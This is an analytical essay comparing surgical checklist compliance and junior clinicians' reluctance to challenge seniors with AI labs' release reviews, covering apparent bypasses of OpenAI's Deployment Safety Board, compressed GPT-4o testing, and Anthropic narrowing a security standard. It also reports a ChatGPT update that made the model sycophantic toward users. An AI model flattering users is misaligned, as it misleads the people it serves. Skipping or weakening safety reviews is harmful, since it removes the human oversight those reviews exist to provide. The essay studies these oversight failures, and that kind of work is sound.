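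Many clinicians stay in the room but carry on working. In Colorado, the team stopped other activity for the time-out in 77% of cases, and observers reported that physicians actively participated in only 71%. In Copenhagen, about three-quarters of the people present paused during the three checks. O'Connor, Reddin and colleagues (2013), in *Surgical checklists*, asked 107 theatre staff at an Irish hospital whether they agreed that everyone stops and listens during the checklist. Surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses all most often answered "strongly disagree". In *Prospective Investigation of the Operating Room Time-Out Process*, by contrast, observers saw someone actively distracted in only about a tenth of time-outs.

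Finally, someone can tick the boxes without the team having done the checks. In Copenhagen, the circulating nurse, who moves around the theatre fetching supplies and keeping records, ticked every item for the whole team. If a surgeon skipped his part, the record would show it only if the nurse left the box empty. Turley and Brindle (2026) point out in *Mining the Gap* that the person who reports compliance usually belongs to the team and may be under pressure to report good results. A nurse may also tick a box in good faith because she saw the surgeon glance at the scan.

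In 14 of the 45 Copenhagen operations, the nurses marked less than 65% of the sign-in items as complete, and most of the empty boxes were for the anaesthetists' checks. So they did not tick every box automatically, but they recorded far fewer omissions than the video showed. Nurses may find it uncomfortable to defend an empty box to a senior colleague, for the same reasons that juniors hesitate to speak up.

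### Whether seniority makes compliance worse

Rennie and colleagues found that more experienced surgeons were significantly less likely to start the time-out and less likely to complete it thoroughly. This is the most direct evidence on seniority, but it comes from a single centre, where the habits of a few surgeons could strongly affect the result. Experienced surgeons may also work more often with teams they know well, where introductions are least useful.

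Interviews elsewhere fit this finding. A trauma surgeon quoted in *The use of the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* described very senior doctors who skip the checklist "by force of habit" and junior nurses who lack the authority to enforce it. Staff at a teaching hospital in Lusaka, Zambia, interviewed for *Barriers and enablers to utilisation of the WHO surgical safety checklist*, said that whether anyone used the checklist usually depended on the attitude of the team's most senior members. Junior staff often suggested using it, but some surgeons did not support them.

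The Irish survey seems to contradict this, but the Belgian cameras are better evidence because they recorded what surgeons did. Consultants in the survey were more likely than junior doctors to say that they start the checklist. However, one of the two questions was whether they had ever started it, and consultants have had more years to do so. The other was about what they intended to do.

The survey suggests that senior people can also make a checklist work, which the video study could miss. In *Attitudes and compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist*, Tan, Ngwayi and colleagues (2021) observed 860 operations in five Chinese hospitals and found that teams were less likely to complete the surgeon's items when a nurse led the time-out. An American surgeon interviewed for *Using i-PARIHS to assess implementation of the Surgical Safety Checklist* led the time-out personally because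 only the surgeon could "make the whole room stop". But a nurse from New Zealand warned that if the surgeon rushes through the list, a nursing student in the corner who notices a mistake will not speak up.

Whether seniority helps or harms compliance therefore depends largely on the individual. A hospital with a conscientious chief surgeon may have excellent compliance and could lose it when she retires. This is a serious weakness in a check meant to bind everyone, because the people most likely to follow it are those who need it least.

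### How good are the surgeons' objections?

Surgeons who skip items often say the checklist doesn't suit their work well. They have a point about introductions, which add little when the same five people have worked together all week. Biffl and colleagues also accept that a surgeon may see no need to discuss the critical steps of a routine hernia repair. But teams are less stable than they may seem. The staff in Copenhagen often changed during an operation, for breaks or at the end of a shift, and nobody repeated the checks when a new person arrived.

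The objection is also an argument for adapting the list, which the WHO encourages hospitals to do. A surgeon who finds an item pointless can ask the hospital to remove it for everyone, after others have had a chance to disagree. But adapting the list doesn't guarantee that teams will complete it. Teams in Copenhagen completed fewer than half the items when filmed, even though their list had been adapted to local practice and expanded to 28 items.

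A much weaker objection than the complaint about fit is some clinicians' belief that the errors the checklist is meant to catch would never happen where they work. Staff at all three hospitals in the British and African study believed this, although surgeons at one had operated on the wrong patients and surgeons at another on the wrong part of a patient's body. Wrong-site surgery is so rare that a surgeon could skip the check for years without consequences, and it would then seem useless to her whether or not it was.

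The complaint about duplication has some merit when it concerns paperwork. The Irish hospital required three signatures for the time-out, and many staff saw them as an obstacle. Repeating the checks themselves is easier to defend, because the second person may catch what the first one missed. The Irish staff's written comments were split on repetition, with two complaining of too much and three of too little.

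Repetition can also upset patients. Tan and colleagues surveyed 846 surgeons and theatre staff across China, and about half had seen a conscious patient become anxious during repeated checks or talk of airway problems and blood loss. A hospital could discuss those risks out of the patient's hearing rather than leave them out.

The objection about delay is the weakest of the main ones. The median time-out in Copenhagen took about 42 seconds, in operations that typically lasted an hour and a half from first cut to closure. The teams were skipping half the items, so a complete time-out would take longer, but even at three times the length it would last only about two minutes. Only 12.7% of the Chinese respondents agreed that the checklist took a long time. Time-outs also sometimes uncover problems. In *Prospective Investigation of the Operating Room Time-Out Process*, most took less than a minute,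 and staff stopped ten of them over a safety concern.

Anaesthetists have a better complaint, which is that the checklist happens at the wrong time. At the Irish hospital, the team often ran through it while the anaesthetist was managing the patient's airway, and every written comment about bad timing came from an anaesthetist. Moving the checklist to a different moment would solve this without shortening it.

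Surgeons and their colleagues also disagree about where the pressure comes from. *The surgical safety checklist* reports what gynaecological teams thought most weakened the time-out. Gynaecologists most often blamed having too many operations to check, while nurses and anaesthetists blamed a surgeon who was eager to start. Both could be true, because a hospital that schedules too many operations puts pressure on the check even if the surgeon is the one who hurries it.

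One likely reason for the disappointing Ontario results is that teams did not properly follow the checklist. A surgeon could also cite those results to argue that the checklist does not save lives, which would be a more serious argument but, for this reason, a partly circular one.

### What this predicts for other reviews

When senior people can treat a review as a formality, the written record will probably overstate how well they complied. The surgical studies suggest that this is most likely when a subordinate keeps the record, someone outside the team wants a high compliance rate, and nobody compares the record with what happened. All three conditions could exist in an AI lab. Staff could file a complete Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report before a release, and the file would not show whether the chief executive had questioned the reviewers at length or only skimmed the summary.

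Some parts of the record should be more reliable than others. Surgical teams usually confirmed the patient's name but often skipped the conversation about what might go wrong. By analogy, a lab under pressure would probably still run its automated tests, because a missing score is easy to notice. The discussion of what the tests might have missed would be easier to cut short, and someone reading "risks discussed" in the minutes would not be able to tell that it had been.

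The gap between reported and actual compliance may be a different size at AI labs, so the hospital results don't establish that labs do only half of what they report. A time-out lasts less than a minute and usually leaves only ticks as a record, whereas a release review can take weeks and produces test results that other people can rerun. Some hospitals also do what they report. In one of the Chinese hospitals, where an inspection team could impose penalties, observers saw close to full compliance. But the Copenhagen time-outs scored 95% on paper and 47% on video, so a nearly perfect record is not enough to show that a team followed the checklist.

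## Do junior clinicians stop a senior colleague who is making a mistake?

When a surgeon skips part of a checklist, the patient's remaining protection is a colleague who objects. Experiments suggest that this protection is unreliable. When someone with a doctor's authority ordered an overdose, one of 22 nurses resisted in one experiment and 16 of 18 did in another. Researchers know much less about whether real senior clinicians listen to objections.

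### Two telephone experiments

In 1966, Charles Hofling and colleagues published an experiment with 22 night-duty nurses at a psychiatric hospital. A researcher calling himself Dr Smith telephoned each nurse and ordered 20 mg of a drug called Astroten for a patient. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. None of the nurses had met Dr Smith, hospital rules did not allow telephone orders, and the drug was not on the ward's stock list. Dr Smith said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation when he arrived in about ten minutes.

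According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, 21 of the 22 nurses went to give the drug. The drug was a placebo, and a hidden observer stopped them before any patient took it.

Deference explains only part of this result. In interviews soon afterwards, about half of the 21 nurses said they had not noticed that the dose was too high. The others had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. The nurses also said that doctors often broke the rule against telephone orders and became seriously annoyed when a nurse refused one. A telephone order had therefore stopped being a warning sign long before Dr Smith called.

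Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 with 18 nurses, and only two prepared to give the overdose. This time, the caller used the name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, and the nurses could talk to their colleagues.

All three changed at once, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered. The doctor's name is the least likely explanation, since a nurse has more reason to trust a known colleague than a stranger. Knowing the drug probably helped, because a nurse who regularly gives Valium is more likely to notice an overdose.

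Colleagues probably helped too. JoVE, a publisher of scientific videos, attributes the fall in compliance to the chance to discuss the order. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments support this. A researcher told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. *Meta-Milgram*, which pools 21 versions of the experiment, found that 43.6% of 740 participants obeyed to the end. In versions where other people pressed the participant to refuse, only 10% obeyed to the end. Being free to consult a colleague is a weaker influence than having one urge you to refuse, but it lets a doubtful nurse find out whether someone else has doubts.

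An AI tester who works alone on an unfamiliar capability two days before launch is in a similar position to Hofling's nurses. A tester who knows the type of risk well and can consult others is closer to Rank and Jacobson's.

Hofling's team also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse. The comparison with the nurses in the experiment is rough, because this group was mostly students and nobody was telephoning them with an order. But in 2025, 414 adults who read about Milgram's study also predicted far less obedience than he had found, and expected themselves to obey less than others would. If a lab asks its staff whether they would challenge an executive, their answers will probably be too optimistic.

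The obedience Milgram found in the 1960s still occurs. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, ran a shorter version of his experiment. In one condition, 36 of 40 participants pressed all ten switches.

### Wrong orders in simulated emergencies

More recent medical experiments use simulators, with an actor or colleague playing the senior doctor. In *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (Sydor, Bould and Naik, 2013), a supervisor ordered trainee anaesthetists to give blood to a patient who had refused transfusions under any circumstances for religious reasons. Most complied. The researchers made the team less hierarchical for some trainees, but most of those trainees did not question the order either.

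*Potential confounder in the ethical dilemma of challenging authority* (2013), a letter about the study, points out that the supervisor's order to give blood makes this result harder to interpret. A trainee who complies may be obeying the supervisor, or may be unwilling to let a patient die. The American Medical Association's *Challenging the “hidden curricula” in residency programs* attributes the compliance to deference, but both motives could have played a part.

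Delaloye and colleagues (2020) asked 48 teams to resuscitate a simulated child, and an actor playing a senior physician ordered the wrong drug for the child's heart rhythm. Half the teams followed the order, according to Simply Psychology. Members of those teams tended to be worse at challenging each other, and the actor tended to have behaved more hierarchically toward them.

Violato and colleagues (2022) tested whether people would intervene when they had not been given an order. They had 59 respiratory therapy and paramedic students watch actors playing a senior anaesthetist repeatedly fail to insert a breathing tube into a mannequin. Thirty-eight students directly challenged the anaesthetist and 21 did not. Some actors came across as dismissive rather than authoritative, so the students did not all face the same kind of senior. The students had also trained recently, and a simulation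 carries none of the career risk of a real ward.

These newer results fall between those of the two telephone experiments. A third to a half of people or teams failed to stop an obvious error, which is far better than 21 out of 22 but still too many for a hospital to rely on junior staff as a check.

### Whether a senior's manner matters

Medical students speak up much more often to a surgeon who has invited them to. *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (Salazar et al., 2014) randomly assigned 55 students to assist a surgeon who was either encouraging or discouraging. The students first learned to burn tissue before cutting it. During a simulated operation to remove a fallopian tube, the encouraging surgeon used lines such as "Your opinion is important." The discouraging one said, "Do what I say. Save questions for next time."

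The surgeon then told each student to cut without burning. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students (82%) questioned the instruction and did not cut, compared with 8 of 27 (30%) in the discouraged group.

The trial had no neutral group, so it is unclear whether encouragement made students more likely to speak up or discouragement made them less likely to. If discouragement caused most of the difference, a hospital mainly needs its surgeons to stop snapping at people, but if encouragement did, even polite surgeons need to ask for objections.

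*Power and conflict* (Friedman, Hayter and Everett, 2015) found a much smaller difference. In the study, 34 anaesthesia trainees managed a simulated airway emergency with a consultant who was either strict or inclusive. The consultant's clearly wrong decisions gave each trainee four opportunities to object. The median best score for how well trainees challenged him was 3.0 with the strict consultant and 3.5 with the inclusive one, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). Trainees in both groups challenged him ineffectively.

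With only 34 trainees, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The surgical students also had an easier task, because they had just learned the rule the surgeon was breaking and could prevent the mistake by not cutting. The anaesthesia trainees had to persuade an expert to change course during an emergency.

A chief executive who opens a release meeting by asking what worries the testers will therefore probably hear more concerns than one who opens with the launch date. But a friendly tone may not be enough if the testers then have to win a technical argument against him.

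### Reporting, hinting and openly disagreeing

People who do speak up often stop well short of disagreeing. For *Facing hierarchy* (2022), Garber, Posner and colleagues interviewed eight residents (doctors training in a specialty) after a simulated birth in Ottawa. The baby's heart trace showed that an urgent caesarean was needed, but the supervising physician, played by a more senior resident, declined to act.

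Some residents described the heart trace accurately but left the supervisor to draw the conclusion. One reasoned that a supervisor who decides to wait is "taking that responsibility on", so a resident who has passed on the information has done their job.

Other residents hinted, framing the facts so that the supervisor might reach the right decision on their own. One deliberately avoided phrases like "this baby might die". When hinting failed, residents found ways to accept the result. One played down the urgency, saying that an immediate caesarean would probably have led to the same outcome.

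The most forceful residents disagreed openly. They looked for support from nurses and other colleagues, and one described moving the patient to the operating theatre whether or not the supervisor agreed. These residents talked about the patient as their own responsibility. An earlier study of nurses, summarised by JoVE, similarly found that those who refused to comply had a stronger sense of personal responsibility than those who complied.

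Eight interviews cannot show how common each approach is, but they do show why counting the people who "spoke up" can mislead. A resident who only reads out the heart trace could be counted, despite not having told the person in charge that the decision is wrong. So could an AI tester who only reports to senior leadership that a model's safeguards stopped 88% of dangerous requests.

The residents were indirect for understandable reasons. They worried that they might be mistaken, that a bad evaluation could keep them from getting a job, and that an open dispute would frighten the patient. But a supervisor who is busy or already committed to a plan may miss a hint. The Association of Anaesthetists' *Speak up! Barriers to challenging erroneous decisions of seniors in anaesthesia* recommends a "crisp" challenge that combines a statement with a question. A junior might say, "Her oxygen is at 80%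 and falling. I think we should stop and try another airway. Do you agree?" A challenge like this is hard for the senior to miss and still allows that the junior may be wrong.

### Which concerns people keep to themselves

Clinicians are much more willing to point out a technical mistake than to criticise a senior colleague's behaviour. *Speaking up about traditional and professionalism-related patient safety threats* (Martinez, Lehmann and colleagues, 2017) surveyed interns and residents at six American academic medical centres about two hypothetical cases, one involving a traditional safety threat and the other unprofessional behaviour. Among respondents who thought the patient could come to serious harm, 71% said they would raise the safety threat with an attending physician (a fully qualified senior doctor), but only 20% said they would raise the unprofessional behaviour.

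Their accounts of real events show a smaller gap in the same direction. About half the respondents had seen a traditional safety threat, and 71% of those said they had spoken up about it. Three-quarters had seen unprofessional behaviour, and 46% of those said they had spoken up. More respondents named fear of conflict as a barrier to speaking up about unprofessional behaviour (58%) than about a traditional threat (42%). Only 47% of the 1,800 people invited answered the survey, and those who did may care more about safety than those who did not.

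The lower figure is more relevant to overrides at AI labs. A tester can tell a chief executive fairly comfortably that someone ran a test on the wrong version of a model. It is much harder to tell him that he is cutting the tests short because a competitor is about to launch, because that means criticizing him. Staff would also have to criticize an executive to object when he shortens a review or moves a reviewer to another job.

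The colleague's rank also matters. The American Medical Association's *To err is human. To speak up?* reports that, across all respondents in the same survey, about nine in ten would raise the safety threat with a nurse, intern or resident, but only about six in ten with an attending. The gap was smaller in *Saudi radiology trainees’ insights on safety and professionalism in the workplace*, a survey of 81 trainees, where 67% would point out a breach of sterile technique to a nurse and 57% to an attending.

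Junior clinicians do stop many errors. In *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate*, 69% of 771 trainees with clinical experience in Colombia, Mexico and Spain said they had prevented a colleague from making an error in the past month. More than a third had also stayed silent in a risky situation. The colleagues they corrected were not necessarily senior, so the 69% figure may be weak evidence about steep hierarchies.

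Some hospital staff find it easier to challenge seniors because of their specialty or role. Troughton, Mariano and colleagues (2019) interviewed 20 staff at a London hospital group for *Understanding determinants of infection control practices in surgery*. A vascular registrar, a doctor still in training, found very senior people harder to challenge. But an infection pharmacist was comfortable correcting consultants because infection was the pharmacist's specialty. A cardiac registrar described a nurse who never operates but "is empowered to actually cause a fuss" when people do the wrong thing. A microbiology consultant thought hierarchy mattered only within a team, and that an outside expert could ignore it.

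Staff also found it useful to cite a written policy, although many found the policies hard to obtain. A nurse who cites a rule is enforcing the hospital's judgement, so the surgeon has less reason to take the objection as a personal challenge. Written rules should help an AI lab's reviewers in the same way, provided that the executive they are challenging cannot quickly rewrite the rules.

### Whether training helps

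Hospitals have mostly tried to solve the problem by teaching juniors to be more assertive. In graded assertiveness, the speaker starts gently and becomes more direct if the senior does not respond. CRICO, which insures Harvard's hospitals against malpractice claims, recommends several scripts, including CUS, in which the speaker moves from "I'm concerned" to "I'm uncomfortable" and then to "this is a safety issue". CRICO also wants each work area to agree on standard wording, so that the senior recognises the warning.

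WFSA's *Patient Safety* explains the two-challenge rule for anaesthetists. If a senior dismisses a junior's concern, the junior raises it again and, if that also fails, takes stronger action, such as calling another senior colleague. The rule makes a nurse who repeats a concern less likely to seem insubordinate, because she is following hospital policy.

There is little evidence that training clinicians to speak up works. *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer et al., 2016) tested a 50-minute workshop on 71 practising anaesthetists from five Boston institutions. The study randomly assigned 35 to take the workshop before a simulated operation and 36 to take it afterwards. The operation included three events that called for speaking up, one each to a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist. The workshop made no statistically significant difference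 in any of the three.

A trial of this size could have missed a small benefit, but it should have detected a large one. The hurdles participants mentioned most often suggest why the workshop failed. They included uncertainty about the problem, respect for the other person's experience and the expected repercussions. A short class can teach people what to say, but it does little to make them surer of their facts or to change what happens to them afterwards.

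*Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017) reported a better result. Anaesthesia residents who learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor did better in a simulated emergency than those who had only general teamwork training. Residents may have fewer settled habits than practising anaesthetists, and the training content may have been better, which could explain the difference. Neither trial tested the two-challenge rule on its own, and better performance in a simulator does not establish that clinicians will use the technique on a real consultant they depend on for references.

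Researchers who have reviewed efforts to help clinicians speak up are not very encouraging. O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020) systematically reviewed interventions to improve psychological safety and speaking up, and described a "dearth" of research on what works. Psychological safety is the shared belief that it is safe to take risks with colleagues, such as asking a question or admitting a mistake. Taylor and colleagues (2024) judged training in challenge scripts "largely unsuccessful", partly because it overlooks the leader's responsibility for making challenges safe. That criticism fits the results of the surgical trial, in which a few sentences from the surgeon had a large effect on students who had received no assertiveness training in the experiment.

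Training whole teams has produced mixed results. *Conflict in intensive care units* (Jabaley, Brummell and colleagues, 2026) cites one intensive care programme that reported fewer serious complications and deaths, and a large surgical programme associated with lower mortality. It also cites a controlled trial at several sites in which training changed neither clinicians' behaviour nor patients' outcomes. The successful programmes combined several measures, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from people speaking up.

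Another option is to give someone the job of disagreeing. Jabaley and colleagues report that a formal devil's advocate improves decisions in controlled studies, though mostly outside medicine. They also found that disagreement about the substance of a decision helps most in teams near the top of an organisation, and when researchers judge the quality of a specific decision rather than overall output. Both conditions fit a meeting about whether to release an AI model. The disagreement also has to stay separate from personal conflict, which is harder when one person in the meeting controls everyone else's job.

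### Whether seniors listen

A junior clinician can speak up clearly and still fail to prevent harm. MDDUS's *Axing the totem pole* describes a junior doctor whose senior pressed him to inject the cancer drug vincristine into a patient's spine. The junior doctor voiced his concerns but then gave the injection, and the 18-year-old patient died. In another case, a doctor warned that a child with chickenpox was developing a life-threatening complication. The senior doctor sent the child home, where the child died that night.

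*Is the "Surgical Personality" a Threat to Patient Safety?* (Bosk, 2006) describes an operation in which silence and a refusal to listen both caused harm. A surgeon was placing a device to deliver drugs into the bloodstream of a seven-year-old with leukaemia. An X-ray technician and the anaesthetist saw the guidewire apparently enter the heart, but they said nothing because the surgeon was known for berating people who offered advice.

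When the child's blood pressure fell, the anaesthetist did speak up. He said the device was in the sac around the heart and demanded that the surgeon drain the sac immediately. The surgeon insisted on removing the device and closing the incision first. The child deteriorated for ten minutes, then improved as soon as someone drained the fluid. Better assertiveness training might have helped with the first failure, but by the second the anaesthetist was already as assertive as he could reasonably be expected to be.

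The simulation experiments can measure how strongly a junior objects, but not how often a real supervisor would have given way, because the senior follows a script. In Ottawa, the researchers had told the senior resident to take no action on the heart trace.

*Poor resident-attending intraoperative communication may compromise patient safety* surveyed 38 surgical trainees and 23 attendings at one teaching institution. Between 74% and 78% recalled an occasion when a trainee had spoken up and prevented harm. This suggests that seniors listen at least some of the time, but respondents who recalled one such occasion may also have seen seniors dismiss many other warnings.

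Clinicians' responses to a warning seem to depend partly on who gives it. In *The influence of professional identity on how the receiver receives and responds*, 208 clinicians imagined receiving a warning from a colleague. How they expected to respond depended on the speaker's profession or seniority and on how considerately the speaker phrased the warning. The cases were hypothetical, and people probably overestimate how well they take criticism, just as Hofling's second group overestimated how well they would resist orders.

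Some researchers now want to train the listener as well. *Identification of the barriers and enablers for receiving a speaking up message* treats a warning as the start of a negotiation, in which both people are responsible for agreeing what to do next. The senior's reply also affects everyone else in the room. According to *The flip side of speaking up* (2020), a study of operating theatres, it can strengthen the team or cause distress and tension. A nurse who watches a surgeon humiliate a colleague for asking a question learns that she may be treated the same way if she asks one.

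Senior staff are poorly placed to judge how well they listen. Jabaley and colleagues report that physicians consistently rate collaboration with nurses more highly than the nurses do. In *‘More than Just a Personal Assistant’*, Australian anaesthetic nurses described adapting to anaesthetists' preferences and temperaments instead of challenging them, which an anaesthetist could easily mistake for agreement. Similarly, an AI lab's safety staff are a better source than its chief executive on whether they feel free to object, even if the chief executive sincerely believes they always do.

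In some workplaces, a person who spots a danger can stop the work without having to persuade anyone. Bosk notes that on an aircraft carrier, flight deck crew of any rank can wave off a landing. OpenAI likewise expects its staff to pause work over an unresolved security alarm, but its Preparedness Framework does not give a tester who has doubts about a release the power to stop it.

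## What has happened when AI executives wanted a release?

No safety process is publicly known to have stopped a chief executive who was determined to release a model. In the closest case, OpenAI's chief executive told the chief technology officer, by her account, that a model could skip review, but she sent it to the reviewers anyway. In other cases, a model reached users before its review, or testers had too little time. OpenAI and Anthropic have also held models back, but in those cases their leaders chose to wait.

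Most of the detailed cases come from OpenAI, partly because several of its former leaders testified under oath at a trial in spring 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and now runs a rival, had sued it.

### GPT-4 in India, 2022

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint review panel, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). OpenAI has described the DSB as approving deployments of models above a certain capability level, so on paper it had more power than the SAG, which mostly advises. In 2022, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in a version of Bing in India before the DSB had approved it.

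The evidence that this happened is strong. Microsoft first denied the test and then admitted it, after a former OpenAI employee and journalists had raised it, according to a 2024 letter from Senator Warren's office to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026) reported that Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until 2024, described the incident in court.

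The test bypassed review, but it is less clear that an OpenAI executive was behind it. According to the published accounts, Microsoft ran the test, and Altman's main fault was keeping quiet about it. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of the New Yorker, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, reported that he briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Tasha McCauley, a director, found out when an employee pulled her aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the time, said the missing review was "completely ignored".

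Campbell didn't think the model was very risky, but she objected because she thought OpenAI needed reliable habits before its models became more powerful. That is the right reason to care about the case, just as a surgeon who skips a check is a worry even when the operation is routine. thezvi thinks the test still had a lasting effect, because the chatbot's "Sydney" persona ended up in the data that later models learned from.

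In response, OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. She may well be right, but the comparison is irrelevant to what happened in India.

The case also showed that one company's deployment gate does not stop a partner that already has the model and is willing to ignore the gate. This weakness had little to do with anyone's character. Microsoft had a copy of GPT-4, so it could offer the model to users without OpenAI launching anything.

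### What Altman told the board about GPT-4

That same winter, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that the panel had approved only one. This comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who relied on insiders' accounts.

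In a 2024 podcast covered by Silicon UK, Toner said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes "on multiple occasions". She wasn't under oath and had reason to defend her 2023 vote to dismiss Altman, but as a director she was well placed to know what the board had been told.

It is uncertain whether this was an override. Telling the board something false would be part of a bypass only if OpenAI then shipped an enhancement that the panel would have stopped, and the summary of Hagey's account does not establish that. The false statement did weaken the board's oversight, because a director who believes that the panel has approved a feature has no reason to ask about it. The board is the only body inside the company that can reverse the chief executive's decision.

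The hospital studies found a similar weakness. Nurses ticked boxes for checks that video showed had never happened. In both settings, people relying on a summary could find the error only by comparing the summary with another source.

GPT-4's testing also seems to have been thin. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, a red-team volunteer writing as cognitiverevolution recalled about 30 participants, of whom only half were engaged and most had little skill at writing prompts. One participant's recollection is modest evidence, and it does not suggest that an executive cut the testing short. But a weak review produces few objections for an executive to override.

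### Murati checks with the lawyer, 2023

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, described the best-documented attempt to skip a review in a video deposition played in court in May 2026. She testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the DSB. Asked whether that was true, as she understood it, she answered "No." *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she confirmed with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, that what he and Altman were saying "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure that the DSB reviewed the model.

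The New Yorker reported that the model was GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

Murati took part in both conversations. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) notes that she would face a penalty if she lied about them. She founded a company that competes with OpenAI, which gives her a motive to make Altman look bad. But it is harder to dismiss her as an enemy because she publicly supported his return after the board fired him in 2023, and in her deposition she called her criticism "completely management related".

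Altman may have been mistaken rather than lying. A lawyer might have said that a model similar to an approved one probably did not need a new review, and Altman might have taken this as a ruling. That would make him less blameworthy, but it would matter little for the safety process, because the model would have skipped its review either way.

Altman defended his honesty in general terms when he testified. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quotes him as saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Musk's lawyer asked whether he always told the truth, he said he was sure there had been times in his life when he did not, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Neither answer addresses what he told Murati about the lawyers.

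Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went further than Murati, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra. That conflicts with Murati's testimony that she sent the model to the DSB, and her account is better evidence because she was there. Molo put his version to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's team was paying $1,500 an hour, and Schizer said that no board should accept such conduct. But Schizer was assuming that Molo's facts were true, so his answer is not evidence for them.

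The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The suit was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled Murati.

If Murati's account is right, this bypass of the DSB failed because she could check Altman's claim with one conversation, and because she was senior enough to question the company's top lawyer and send the model to the reviewers herself. A tester two levels down might well have accepted the claim. Most of the nurses in Rank and Jacobson's study refused to give an overdose, and they had a similar advantage, because they could talk to a colleague before acting. Nothing in Murati's account suggests that the DSB itself noticed that a model was about to skip its review.

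### The missing computing power

Murati was on the other side of a later dispute, over computing power for OpenAI's superalignment team, which was studying how to keep very capable AI under human control. In mid-2023, OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told the New Yorker that the team received 1% to 2% of the company's computing power. A researcher said most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips.

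Researchers on the team believed that OpenAI was saving the better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this. Jan Leike, who led the team with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, complained to Murati. She told him that the commitment had never been realistic and that he should stop pressing.

The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because the promise covered computing power secured by mid-2023 and the company kept buying more. A team that received its full share could have ended up with much less than a fifth of the total. But that would hardly explain a shortfall this large by itself, and Murati did not defend the original figure.

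This looks like pressure on a safety team, but the team did long-term research and did not review releases, so denying it computing power would not have cleared any particular model for release. The episode is better evidence of how firmly OpenAI keeps a promise to its safety staff when the promise becomes hard to keep. Murati protected the review in one case and gave up on the resources in the other, which also suggests that a safety process should not depend on finding the right executive.

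### GPT-4o, 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, five months after publishing the first version of its Preparedness Framework. Leike resigned within days of the launch, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In July, the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the framework's tests into about a week to meet the launch date. A former employee described the safety work as "rushed and not very solid", and the letter from Senator Warren's office quoted that description a month later.

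OpenAI told the newspaper that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In the company's favor, outside testers worked on successive versions of the model for months.

Both accounts can be true. Outsiders may have spent months looking for ways to make the model misbehave while OpenAI's own staff had a week for the tests of catastrophic risk, which work best on a nearly finished model. The evidence for the short deadline is reasonably good, since it came from people inside the company and OpenAI didn't deny the pressure in its reply. There is much weaker evidence that the deadline changed the outcome, since nobody has shown that another two weeks would have revealed a danger in GPT-4o. A short deadline is an override only if more testing would have delayed or changed the release.

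It is also unclear who imposed the deadline. An executive may have refused a request for more time, or nobody may have asked because the date already seemed fixed. The junior doctors who expected their supervisor to ignore them often said little, and their silence would have looked like agreement in the notes.

### The sycophantic ChatGPT update, 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company began withdrawing it within days. In an account published about a week after the release, OpenAI said that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, a decision it later called wrong.

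OpenAI's release of the update is the clearest example at any lab of decision-makers rejecting testers' concerns, and the evidence is unusually good because OpenAI was admitting a mistake. But the rejection was mild, because the testers only felt that something was wrong, while the decision-makers had data showing that users liked the update. Most managers would have gone with the data. As with the Ottawa medical residents who hinted at a problem with a baby's heart trace, it is hard to know how clearly anyone told the decision-makers to stop.

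The Preparedness Framework would probably not have helped, because it covers small updates only if a model's capabilities have risen unexpectedly, and it does not list flattery as a severe harm. OpenAI later promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the measurements looked fine. That directly addresses what went wrong, although the company's leaders still decide when an impression is serious enough.

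### Cases at other labs

In May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models. The standard no longer covered some insiders with extensive access to the systems that handle a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic had placed under that standard.

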